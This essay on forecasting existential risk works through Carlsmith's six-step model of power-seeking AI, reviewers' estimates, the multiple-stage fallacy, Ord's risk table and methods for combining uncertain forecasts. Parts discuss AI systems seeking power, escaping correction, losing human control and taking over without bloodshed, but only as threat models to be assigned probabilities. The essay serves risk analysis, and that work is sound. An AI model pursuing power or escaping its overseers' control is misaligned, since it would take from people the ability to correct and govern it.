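Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both estimated 2%, but they disagreed about almost every step. Wallace thought that people were unlikely to build such systems by 2070, but that serious damage was almost certain if the first three steps happened. The reviewer thought that people would very probably build them, but that warnings and corrections would very probably prevent the damage.

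The philosopher David Thorstad's total, at the bottom of the table, is about one in five million. Carlsmith's product is roughly 230,000 times as high, and two steps account for most of that ratio. Carlsmith's figure for alignment is 400 times Thorstad's, and his figure for disempowerment is 80 times Thorstad's. The remaining steps together contribute a factor of about seven. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build the systems.

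He still disputes the idea behind the later steps, "instrumental convergence". This is roughly the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the leading defences of this claim do not establish what the argument for catastrophe requires.

Some of the differences may come from how the reviewers read the steps. Aschenbrenner and Tarsney were partly answering a question about value. Aschenbrenner gave the last step only 50% because he thought systems that escaped correction might have values slightly different from ours, or even better ones. Tarsney thought it plausible that in some of these scenarios humans ought to have given the systems power anyway. The second anonymous reviewer may have given the last step a tiny probability because they misread it.

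Kokotajlo's numbers raise a different problem. They multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. One possible explanation for the missing 21 points is that he expected catastrophes that skip some of the steps. Nearly any AI takeover would involve great damage, a loss of human power and a worse future, so the steps it could most easily skip are incentives and alignment. By Kokotajlo's figures, there is a 25% chance that people can build the systems but at least one of those two steps fails:

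0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.75) = 0.25.

For alternative routes to supply 21 points, catastrophe would have to follow in about 86% of those cases, but his numbers give only 84% when both steps hold. It would be strange if an AI takeover were more likely when incentives were weak or alignment was manageable, so alternative routes can probably explain only part of the gap.

He may also have thought that his step-by-step numbers were too low. He objected to the report partly because arguments with many steps tend to produce low totals. If we keep his 77% for feasibility, his other five numbers would have to average about 97%, instead of 89%, for the total to reach 65%. He also argued for giving some weight to the views of pessimists, and a forecaster can reasonably use such evidence to adjust a total without knowing which step to change. But readers then need to know that the total was adjusted, because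 they can't work out the reason from the product alone.

Other reviewers objected to the choice of steps. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replaced the six steps with three and reached 77%. Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, suspected that asking how we might fail to avoid catastrophe biases people towards low estimates. He would rather ask how we might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Under that framing, safety, rather than catastrophe, may depend on several conditions all being met.

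### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people should stop using long chains because they are so misleading. He calls the problem the *multiple-stage fallacy*. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates it with a political forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures for the last two stages.

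Yudkowsky mainly objects that people fail to update on the earlier steps when they estimate the later ones. Silver knew about conditional probability, but he was probably imagining the Trump of August 2015 trying to win delegates the following spring, when he should have been imagining a Trump who had already surprised everyone four times. As in the flood example, the mistake is to overlook that early successes are evidence about hidden causes, such as how much voters like a candidate, that also affect the later stages. Even people who try to account for this find it hard to learn as much from imagining a surprise as they would from seeing it.

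Even so, the example does not show that 2% was too low in August 2015. Silver could have given the last two stages a combined probability of 75% and still reached about 2% by giving each of the first four stages 38%. Arbital itself allows that a low initial probability may have been reasonable. The markets' later price is much better evidence that his numbers for the final stages were wrong than that his total was too low.

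Yudkowsky had called the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics a "ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone will later revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on all the earlier steps going right, and had said so in a footnote. He had also tried to imagine what the world would be like if those steps had gone right. For example, if society could scan a frozen brain and simulate it, computers would probably be powerful and cheap, so he gave little weight to the worry that the simulation would be too expensive to run. But he agreed that people find it hard to take imagined evidence into account, and he trusted such predictions less as a result.

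Yudkowsky also complains that people ignore alternative routes to an outcome. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to make the fight unnecessary. A chain that includes an optional step gives the probability of one particular path, which is lower than the probability of the outcome. Kaufman answered that his problem had only one serious path. The main alternative was to revive the frozen body itself, and he gave that less than a 0.1% chance of working because the chemicals that protect the tissue are toxic. The criticism applies more clearly to Carlsmith's report, but he had acknowledged it by calling the product of his probabilities a lower bound. The remaining dispute is whether adding one or two percentage points was enough.

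Another criticism is that multiplying steps gives estimates that are too low because people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Suppose we divide an event with a 90% chance into ten steps. The steps would need to average about 99% each. Someone who never goes above 90% would get at most 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, or 12% with twenty steps. Someone who wanted to make the event look unlikely could keep adding steps. Arbital notes that people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this error, because they have learned to distrust a figure like 90%. The markets' 75% for Trump required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention.

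Kaufman agreed that forecasters have to guard against this. An early version of his estimate included so many categories of unknown problems that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for "other reasons". He noticed the inconsistency and reduced them. He also denied adding steps to get a low answer, since he had hoped cryonics would work and had decided in advance how high the probability would need to be for him to sign up.

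Reluctance to give extreme numbers can push totals up as well as down. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone can reach an inflated total by giving moderate probabilities to many separate routes and adding them up.

Other defenders of the method make the more basic point that the chain rule is true. If each input is correct and conditional on the earlier steps, the product is the probability that every step happens, however many there are. The "fallacy" is therefore a set of mistakes in choosing inputs and in deciding which outcome the product describes. Yudkowsky would accept the mathematics, but he claims that people make these mistakes so reliably that they would do better without the method. One wrong forecast by a famous statistician and one disputed estimate for cryonics are very little evidence for that, and Kaufman said that settling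 the question would take many more examples. His own example was that businesses often estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the shares who complete each stage, which he thought worked much better than guessing the final number. However, businesses can usually measure those shares, and nobody can measure the probabilities of the steps to an AI takeover.

Carlsmith replies that short arguments are biased too, because they can leave out steps that the conclusion needs. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI takeover directly may imagine a vivid story and forget that a takeover requires developers to deploy a dangerous system and everyone else to fail to contain it. A single guess is therefore not necessarily better than a long chain, even if long chains are biased.

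His three-step version is only a weak test of this. If reluctance to give high probabilities had pulled the six-step total down, the shorter version should have produced a clearly higher total, and it did not. But he already knew what answer he expected. A better test would be to give each version to a separate group of people who had seen neither.

### When steps come true

A chain also implies how our estimate should change as its steps come true. If we learn that step 1 has happened, and learn nothing else relevant, we divide the product by the probability we gave to step 1. With Carlsmith's numbers, this gives 5.1% / 0.65 = 7.9%. If strong incentives also turn out to exist, we divide by 0.80 and get 9.9%. The remaining four credences stay the same, because they were already conditional on both steps.

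The 7.9% helped convince Carlsmith that his 5% estimate was too low. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he explains that he noticed the problem soon after publishing the report. If he ever faced machines that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion, his numbers implied that he should be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine, but he expected to be much more frightened than that. To reach an overall 10% with feasibility still at 65%, he would have to believe that catastrophe was about 15% likely once people could build the systems, nearly twice the original figure. Other forecasters can check their own chains by asking whether they would still accept the later probabilities if the early steps had just happened.

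It can be rational to expect that you will become more worried. *Predictable updating about AI risk* gives the example of travelling down a river when you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%. You can't raise it to 10% in advance, because there is also a 20% chance that you will see the sign and lower it to zero. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 8%.

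Because your expected future credence must equal your present one, the chance that your credence will ever double is at most 50%, and the chance that it will ever rise tenfold is at most 10%. By this rule, Carlsmith should have thought it less likely than not in 2021 that his estimate would ever rise from 5% to above 10%. When it did, he doubted that he had received enough surprising evidence to justify the change, and thought he might have been wrong the first time.

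The AI agents of 2026 bear most directly on his first two steps. Customers now pay for systems that plan and carry out long tasks, which is strong evidence that such planning is feasible and in demand. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios for *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Step 1 also requires the systems to understand how gaining power would affect their plans, and people can disagree about how well current agents do this. But a forecaster who still gave feasibility by 2070 only a 65% probability would need a good reason.

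This news should affect some of the reviewers' estimates far more than others. If feasibility is settled, Wallace's product rises from 1.7% to 17%, because he gave step 1 a probability of only about 10%. The first anonymous reviewer's rises only from 2.3% to 2.5%. The two reviewers, who had agreed on about 2%, would now differ by a factor of about seven, even if neither had changed their mind about anything except step 1.

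But people have probably learned other things since 2021. For one thing, step 1 required only that the systems become feasible *by* 2070. If they arrive in the 2020s, the later steps have more than 40 years to happen, compared with only five if they arrive in 2065. Carlsmith's credences for the later steps had to cover both possibilities, so an early arrival is a reason to raise them.

People have also seen how AI systems behave and how institutions react when those systems go wrong. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* describes a spate of incidents in which people lost control of AI systems, after which AI companies and governments suddenly became more interested in preventing others. Its author has become more hopeful over the past year that dangers will emerge gradually, but gives only a 30% chance that this response will be enough. A forecaster could reasonably raise the probability of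 the alignment step because of the incidents and lower the probability of disempowerment because of the response.

Such changes can easily matter more than learning that the first two steps have come true. With both at 100%, raising the probability of the alignment step from 40% to 60% would bring the total to 15%. Lowering it to 20% would bring the total back to 5%, even though two of the six steps had come true.

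Carlsmith does not seem to have published new numbers for the six steps. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology AI companies were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no deadline and did not divide the estimate into steps, so it could be consistent with his 2022 figure of more than 10%, or much higher.

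## Adding up several routes to catastrophe

Carlsmith's six steps describe one route to catastrophe, and he added only a percentage point or two for the others. A forecaster who wants a total for AI, or for all large risks together, has to estimate the probability that at least one of many routes leads to catastrophe. Mathematicians call this the probability of a *union*, and it depends on how much the routes overlap.

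### Exclusive, independent or unknown

For two routes A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term removes the cases in which both happen, which the sum would otherwise count twice. If the routes are mutually exclusive, this term is zero and we can simply add. If they are independent, it equals P(A) × P(B). With more than two independent routes, it is easier to multiply the chances of avoiding each one and subtract the result from 1:

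P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ).

If we don't know how the routes are related, we can only give a range. The total can't be lower than the largest single risk, because whenever that route happens, at least one route has happened. It can't be higher than the sum either, because overlap only ever brings the total down. For three routes with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%, this gives:

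| What we know about the routes | Total |
|---|---|
| No two can both happen | 35% |
| They are independent | 31.6% |
| Nothing | Between 20% and 35% |

The total is 20% if the two smaller catastrophes happen only when the largest one does.

The choice of rule hardly matters when the risks are few and small. Two independent risks of 1% combine to 1.99%, compared with a sum of 2%. With ten risks of 10% each, the sum is 100%, but the combined risk is about 65% if they are independent and could be as low as 10% if they always occur together.

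### Double counting and pre-emption

Two headings in a list of risks can overlap by covering the same event. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord warned that language models were making it easier for malicious people to learn how to engineer and release pathogens. A forecaster could count a resulting pandemic under AI or under engineered pandemics. If they give 10% to AI and 3% to engineered pandemics, and both figures include the same 2 percentage points for this event, the total is 11% rather than 13%.

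A different problem arises when one catastrophe prevents another. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 20% chance of killing everyone before 2060, and AI has a 50% chance of doing so afterwards if anyone is still alive. The total risk is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 60%. Adding 20% and 50% gives 70%, which is too high because it applies the 50% even to cases in which the pandemic has already killed everyone.

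We could reasonably describe the risk from AI in this example as either 50% or 40%. The 40% is the probability that AI causes the *first* catastrophe. Only one catastrophe can come first, so we can add figures of this kind. The 50% is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe if no other has happened already, and we combine figures of that kind by multiplying the chances of survival. Published estimates are rarely labelled as one kind or the other.

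One disaster can also prevent another without killing everyone. For example, a nuclear war that destroyed computer chip factories might delay advanced AI by decades. The two catastrophes would then be less likely to happen together than if they were independent, so the probability of at least one would be closer to the sum of their separate probabilities.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the probability that each of several hazards would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Aird's (2020) database of published estimates includes the full list. The sum and the total assuming independence below follow from Ord's figures.

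| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
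| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% |
| **Sum** | **1 in 5.3** | **19.0%** |
| **Total if independent** | **1 in 5.6** | **17.8%** |
| **Ord's own total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

If the risks are treated as independent, their total rounds to Ord's 1 in 6, while simply adding their probabilities gives a total that rounds to 1 in 5. If we knew nothing about how the risks were related, we could only say that the total was between 10% and 19%.

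The estimates of individual risks are a much larger source of uncertainty than the choice between adding them and assuming independence. Ord warned that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". With the other risks unchanged, the total assuming independence would be 12% if the AI risk were 3.3%, and 36% if it were 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird suspects that even a factor of 3 is too confident. *A critique of The Precipice* praises Ord's mathematics for combining risks but questions his inputs, because they rely on expert intuition and forecasters get almost no feedback on predictions about unprecedented events.

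The third and fourth rows make the list exhaustive. "Other" covers permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, while "unforeseen" covers whatever nobody has thought of yet. Together they contribute 5.3 of the 19 percentage points. They would make up a larger share of the total if Ord had exaggerated the two largest named risks. James Fodor, one of his critics, gave 0.05% for unaligned AI and 0.0002% for extinction from an engineered pandemic, though his AI figure covers only one pathway. With Fodor's figures in Ord's table, the sum falls to 5.7%, and the two catch-all rows account for more than nine tenths of it.

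Aird also points out that Ord never explains exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It might include only systems that seize power, or it might also include people gradually giving up control to AI or deliberately misusing it. Any of these risks that the category leaves out must be counted in a catch-all row, or they are missing from the total.

For natural hazards, we can estimate the combined risk without listing each hazard. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If all natural hazards together had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Toby Ord explained in a 2020 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that this record puts the total natural risk below about 1 in 2,000 per century, including hazards that nobody has discovered. The argument doesn't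 assume anything about how the hazards are related. But it offers little reassurance about new technologies, which have no such record.

### Removing one risk at a time

In an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord considers two independent risks of 10% and 90%. The total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 91%. Removing the larger risk lowers the total by 81 points, to 10%, while removing the smaller one lowers it by only 1 point, to 90%. These reductions sum to 82 points rather than 91 because there is a 9% chance that both catastrophes would happen, in which case preventing just one would not save us.

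Removing an independent risk lowers the total risk by that risk's probability times the chance of surviving all the others, so the benefits of removing two risks have the same ratio as their odds. For example, a 90% risk has odds of 9 and a 10% risk has odds of 1/9, so removing the larger one is 81 times as valuable, even though it is only nine times as likely.

This effect is small for the risks in Ord's table. Removing unaligned AI would lower the independent total by 9.1 percentage points, and removing engineered pandemics would lower it by 2.8. The first reduction is 3.2 times as large as the second, while the probability of catastrophe from unaligned AI is 3 times that from engineered pandemics. Using odds instead of probabilities matters much more to someone who thinks one catastrophe is very likely.

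Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% rather than 3.2%. They asked people to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to reduce three independent risks. On average, participants divided the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Participants may have been adding the chances of survival instead of multiplying them, but a model based on that mistake did not fit their choices well either.

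### Indirect routes and shared causes

A row in a table like Ord's can combine several routes. He told 80,000 Hours that his 0.1% for nuclear war came from a 5% chance of a full-scale war and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. He later explained that, for risks such as nuclear war and supervolcanoes, he had assumed that the collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction. He also assumed that humanity had a 90% chance of recovering from a collapse. Collapse therefore added about as much existential risk as direct extinction, roughly doubling his estimates.

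Together, these remarks imply that a full-scale nuclear war would have a 1% chance of killing everyone directly. It would also have a 10% chance of causing a collapse, after which there would be a one-in-ten chance that humanity never recovered. The 1% is controversial. Luke Oman, who modelled a severe nuclear winter, put the chance that it would leave no survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. If Oman is right, Ord's figure for nuclear war falls by about half, but Ord's total hardly changes.

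Other indirect effects affect several rows of the table. Ord calls something a *risk factor* if it makes existential catastrophes more likely, whether or not it could cause one itself. He guessed that ruling out a war between great powers would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That is 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his figure for nuclear war. We can't add these 1.7 points to the table, because they come largely from risks already listed, such as AI and engineered pandemics. Risk factors also overlap with one another, so removing two of them may reduce risk by less than the sum of their separate effects.

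Ord has said that his estimates for hazards such as nuclear war leave out their role as risk factors. His nuclear figure, for example, excludes the effects of living on the brink of a war that never happens. If he was imagining a peaceful future when he chose 10% for AI, that figure should be higher, and so should his total. But if he was averaging over tense and peaceful futures, the 10% already includes the effect of that tension.

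Some catastrophes require two disasters to happen together. *Compound existential risk* illustrates this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the airport where they collided, and the congestion prevented the planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

Ord doubts that such combinations add much to existential risk, because two independent 1-in-100 events coincide only once in 10,000. If extreme climate change had a 1-in-20 chance of happening and would make a natural pandemic ten times as dangerous, the combination would add less than 0.005 percentage points to his total. He finds it more plausible that the ordinary strain climate change puts on governments could make the largest risks about a tenth higher than they would otherwise be. By his figures for AI and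 engineered pandemics, that would account for about 1.2 percentage points, far more than his 0.1% estimate for climate change itself. He acknowledges that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk take these interactions more seriously than he does.

The quality of the world's response could be a shared cause of nearly every risk. Ord estimated the total risk at 1 in 6, assuming that people make substantial efforts to reduce the risks, and at about 1 in 3 if they continue mostly ignoring them. In a simple model, suppose there is a 50% chance of a response that removes every risk and a 50% chance of business as usual, with every risk at twice the level in his table, so that each risk's average probability matches the table. If the risks are otherwise independent, the total is 33.5% under business as usual and 0% under the good response, for an average of 16.8%. This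 reproduces Ord's 1 in 3 and 1 in 6. But he expected a partial response, not an all-or-nothing one, and rounding explains his total just as well.

In that model, the shared cause reduces the total by only one percentage point, from 17.8% to 16.8%. It makes the catastrophes more likely to happen in the same future, so fewer futures contain at least one. Shared causes have a much larger effect within a single route when several safeguards must all fail, and there they raise the risk.

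Nuclear engineers call this *common-cause failure*. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a cable fire that disabled many of the safety systems at once. The Reactor Safety Study, published later that year, accounted for common causes by choosing a value between a lower and an upper limit on the probability of joint failure. Suppose each of two pumps has a 1-in-100 chance of failing. The probability that both fail is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, and 1 in 100 if whatever disables one always disables the other. The study would have used the geometric mean of these limits, 1 in 1,000, which is a compromise between two assumptions rather than a measurement of how often pumps fail together. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results,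 partly because nobody could adequately quantify common-cause failures. The group could not tell whether the estimated accident probabilities were too high or too low.

AI safeguards could have the same weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, their failures may be correlated. Competition between AI companies is another possible common cause. In 2024 Ord worried that the race between Microsoft and Google would lead to riskier deployments and resistance to useful regulation, and would make it harder to stop if a system seemed too dangerous. Each of these could weaken a safeguard that people were relying on in case another failed.

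Sienicki and Sienicki divide the routes to an AI catastrophe into misaligned systems acting on their own, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They treat these as neither mutually exclusive nor independent. For example, competition can weaken safeguards, and misuse can involve autonomous systems. They write the combined risk as a function of the four, but do not specify the function or try to estimate the risk, which is reasonable but leaves the hardest part of the calculation undone.

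### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's table gives one person's views, while the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts between June and October 2022. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report that participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones. Because nobody could check a forecast for 2100, the organisers also rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast.

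A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the superforecasters' median probabilities for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
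| **Sum of the causes** | **7.98%** | **0.47%** |
| **Total, from a separate question** | **9.05%** | **1%** |

Nuclear weapons account for half of the summed risk of catastrophe, but AI accounts for about four fifths of the summed risk of extinction. The shares differ because the superforecasters' medians imply about an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, compared with roughly 2% for a nuclear catastrophe.

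The total for catastrophe is about one percentage point higher than the sum of the figures for individual causes, and the total for extinction is more than twice the corresponding sum. If the figures came from a single forecaster with an exhaustive list of causes, neither total could exceed its sum. But the tournament's list had no row for other causes, so forecasters could have included unlisted causes in their totals. The pathogen figures also came from a separate survey after the tournament, which not everyone answered.

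Medians also don't have to add up. If three forecasters each give 3% to a different cause and 0% to the other two, the median for every cause is 0%, but the median total is 3%. People may also judge a whole differently from its parts. The published medians do not show how much each explanation contributes, so the gap is not good evidence that individual superforecasters were inconsistent.

An older survey shows a similar gap. According to Aird's database, participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median probability of 19% for human extinction before 2100. Their medians for separate causes included 5% each for superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons, 4% for wars and 2% for an engineered pandemic. The medians for all the listed causes add up to about 16.6%, excluding the separate 1% for nuclear wars, which the figure for wars already covers.

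AI experts in the 2022 tournament were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. Their medians for AI alone, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction by 2100, were each higher than the superforecasters' total for all causes. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, about a month before the release of ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median for AI-caused extinction from 0.225% to 1% when asked to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The original figure for AI, and the totals that include it, are therefore unreliable for anyone who now considers such AI nearly certain to arrive by then.

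### The disjunctive view

Soares and Lifland hold the disjunctive view of AI risk, and they would rather ask what survival requires than what catastrophe requires. The view is named after the disjunction, a logical statement that is true if any one of its parts is true.

Soares argues that several very different things have to go right for a good outcome. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisations that build advanced AI have to make good decisions, and the rest of the world has to be in a state that allows them to use it well. If each of these had a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones went right, the chance of a good outcome would be 12.5%.

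Lifland compares the situation to a strategy board game, in which players aim for positions that make winning very likely. Humanity needs to reach a position in which nobody will deploy an AI system that takes over. He thinks Carlsmith's framing encourages people to imagine one dangerous system and forget how many developers there might be. Suppose there are ten developers, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

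That total depends heavily on whether the developers' risks are independent. If all ten use the same training method, and it is either safe for everyone or dangerous for everyone, the total could be as low as 5%. If at most one developer could cause a catastrophe in any given future, it would be 50%. The number of developers therefore matters most if they are likely to fail for different reasons.

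Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a near-ideal outcome would raise many questions outside his report, such as whether people would misuse well-aligned AI. He agreed that it was important to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland gave 30% to Carlsmith's six-step route and about 35–40% to an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way, so the additional routes seem significant but not dominant in his estimates.

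Listing many routes can also lead people to overestimate the total risk, which is the opposite of the error in the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose someone lists twenty independent routes whose true probabilities are 0.2% each. The correct total is about 4%. If they are reluctant to assign such small probabilities and give each route 2% instead, they will get about 33%. Similarly, someone who lists many conditions for survival and gives each a moderate probability will make survival look very unlikely.

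Like a chain, such an argument fails only if its inputs are wrong. But people who call the case for catastrophe "disjunctive" often don't write down any probabilities, which makes it hard to check whether they are overestimating. Forecasters in the tournament were sometimes willing to use very small numbers. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%. Listing causes didn't inflate their totals either, but this is a weak test because the list had only five causes.

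A useful check is to look for a step that all the routes share. If twenty routes all require an AI system that can outplan humans, and there is a 65% chance that anyone builds one, the combined probability of catastrophe from those routes can't exceed 65%. We can calculate it by multiplying 65% by the chance that at least one route leads to catastrophe if such a system is built. This avoids treating the routes as twenty independent chances of disaster.

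An estimate may need both a chain and a union, because several developers may each be able to cause a catastrophe, and each might have to make several mistakes to do so. A forecaster can calculate a chain for each developer, then combine the results into the probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe, as long as the calculation allows for whatever the developers have in common.

### Routes with and without a catastrophe

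The second term of Sienicki and Sienicki's formula for existential risk covers the permanent losses that a list of disasters leaves out:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss | catastrophe) + P(permanent loss and no catastrophe).

Every future either contains a civilisation-scale catastrophe or does not, so the two parts are mutually exclusive and we can add them without assuming independence. The first part includes every future with both a catastrophe and a permanent loss, even if the catastrophe did not cause the loss. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's story, a supervolcano kills the subjects of a permanent dictatorship that has already ruined the future. This case belongs in the first part even though preventing the eruption would not have saved the future.

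We can use this formula to compare Ord's estimates with those from the tournament. His 16.7% for existential catastrophe is higher than the superforecasters' 9.05% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity. If we ignore the difference between their end dates (2100 and 2120), someone could consistently accept both. Even if every catastrophe that killed that many people led to a permanent loss, the first part of the formula would contribute only 9.05 percentage points. At least 7.6 points would have to come from futures without such a catastrophe, for example through a bloodless AI takeover or a lasting dictatorship.

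That is a minimum, because humanity would probably recover from some catastrophes. If only one in nine led to a permanent loss, the first part would contribute about 1 percentage point and the second would have to contribute nearly 16. The tournament's questions about mass death and extinction did not cover routes that involve neither, such as dictatorships and bloodless takeovers. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' 9.05% but rejected Ord's 16.7% might agree with him about disasters and disagree about these other routes.

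Christiano's 46% estimate for irreversible damage is the sum of 20 percentage points from futures in which most humans die and 26 from futures in which most survive.

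## Uncertain inputs and disagreeing forecasters

Forecasters are rarely sure of the numbers they put into a chain or a list of routes. One person may not know whether a step has a 10% or a 50% chance, and several people may give very different estimates for the same step. The usual response to both problems is to take an average. We can derive the correct average for one uncertain person from the rules of probability, but the best method for a group depends on why its members disagree.

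### When one person is unsure

Suppose a company is about to launch a rocket with a new engine. Its engineers think there is an 80% chance that the design is sound, in which case the launch has a 2% chance of failing. They think there is a 20% chance of a hidden flaw, in which case it has a 40% chance of failing. The design is either sound or flawed, so we can combine these figures as we did for the commuter who takes either the train or the bus:

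P(failure) = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 9.6%.

By the *law of total probability*, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean of the possible probabilities, each weighted by how likely it is to be the right one. If 1,000 companies in the same position each launched a new rocket, about 96 of the launches would fail. An insurer who charged them for a 2% risk, the figure the engineers think most likely, would soon lose money.

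When we multiply several uncertain inputs, the median of the product can be far below its mean. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and a forecaster thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two inputs are independent, their product has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 9%, and a 25% chance of being 81%. The mean is 25%, the product of the average inputs (0.5 × 0.5), but the median is 9%.

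With four such steps, the mean is 6.3% and the median is 0.8%. All four inputs are high in only one case out of 16, but the product is then 66%, and this case supplies about two thirds of the mean. High inputs can't offset low ones. An input of 10% cuts the product to a tenth, and no other input can raise it again, because no probability is above 100%.

The mean also depends on whether the inputs tend to be high or low together. If both steps have a 10% chance or both have a 90% chance, the product is equally likely to be 1% or 81%, and its mean is 41% instead of 25%. In general,

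mean of the product = product of the means + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two inputs rise and fall together. Here it is 0.16. A forecaster who uses properly conditional probabilities, as in the example of the flood barriers, has already allowed for this and doesn't need to add the term.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, used this kind of skew to explain why we see no sign of aliens. Astronomers estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Their best guesses often imply many civilisations. But estimates of some factors could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, so the average number can be large even if we are quite likely to be alone. For example, if a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion alien civilisations or none,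 the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a writer with a background in health economics, applies the method to Carlsmith's model. Its author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Respondents estimated the probability of each step assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence, so the survey left out Carlsmith's first step. It added a step in which nobody deliberately uses the AI to cause a catastrophe, to isolate the risk from out-of-control systems.

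The author then created 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by separately picking a random respondent's answer to each step and multiplying the answers. Just over half of the results were below 3%, but about 5% were at least 50%. The arithmetic mean was about 9.7%.

The headline figure of 1.6% was the *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate it, we convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the odds from all n forecasts together, and take the nth root. We then convert the resulting odds, o, back to a probability, o / (1 + o).

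Several readers objected that 1.6% was the wrong number for making decisions. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, the overall risk must be at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, even if it is zero in every other case. The comparison with aliens also fails, because Sandberg and his co-authors wanted to know how likely it was that the *number* of civilisations was zero, which can't be worked out from the average number. Each of the 5,000 results here is already a probability of catastrophe, so someone who thinks they are all equally likely to be correct should use their arithmetic mean.

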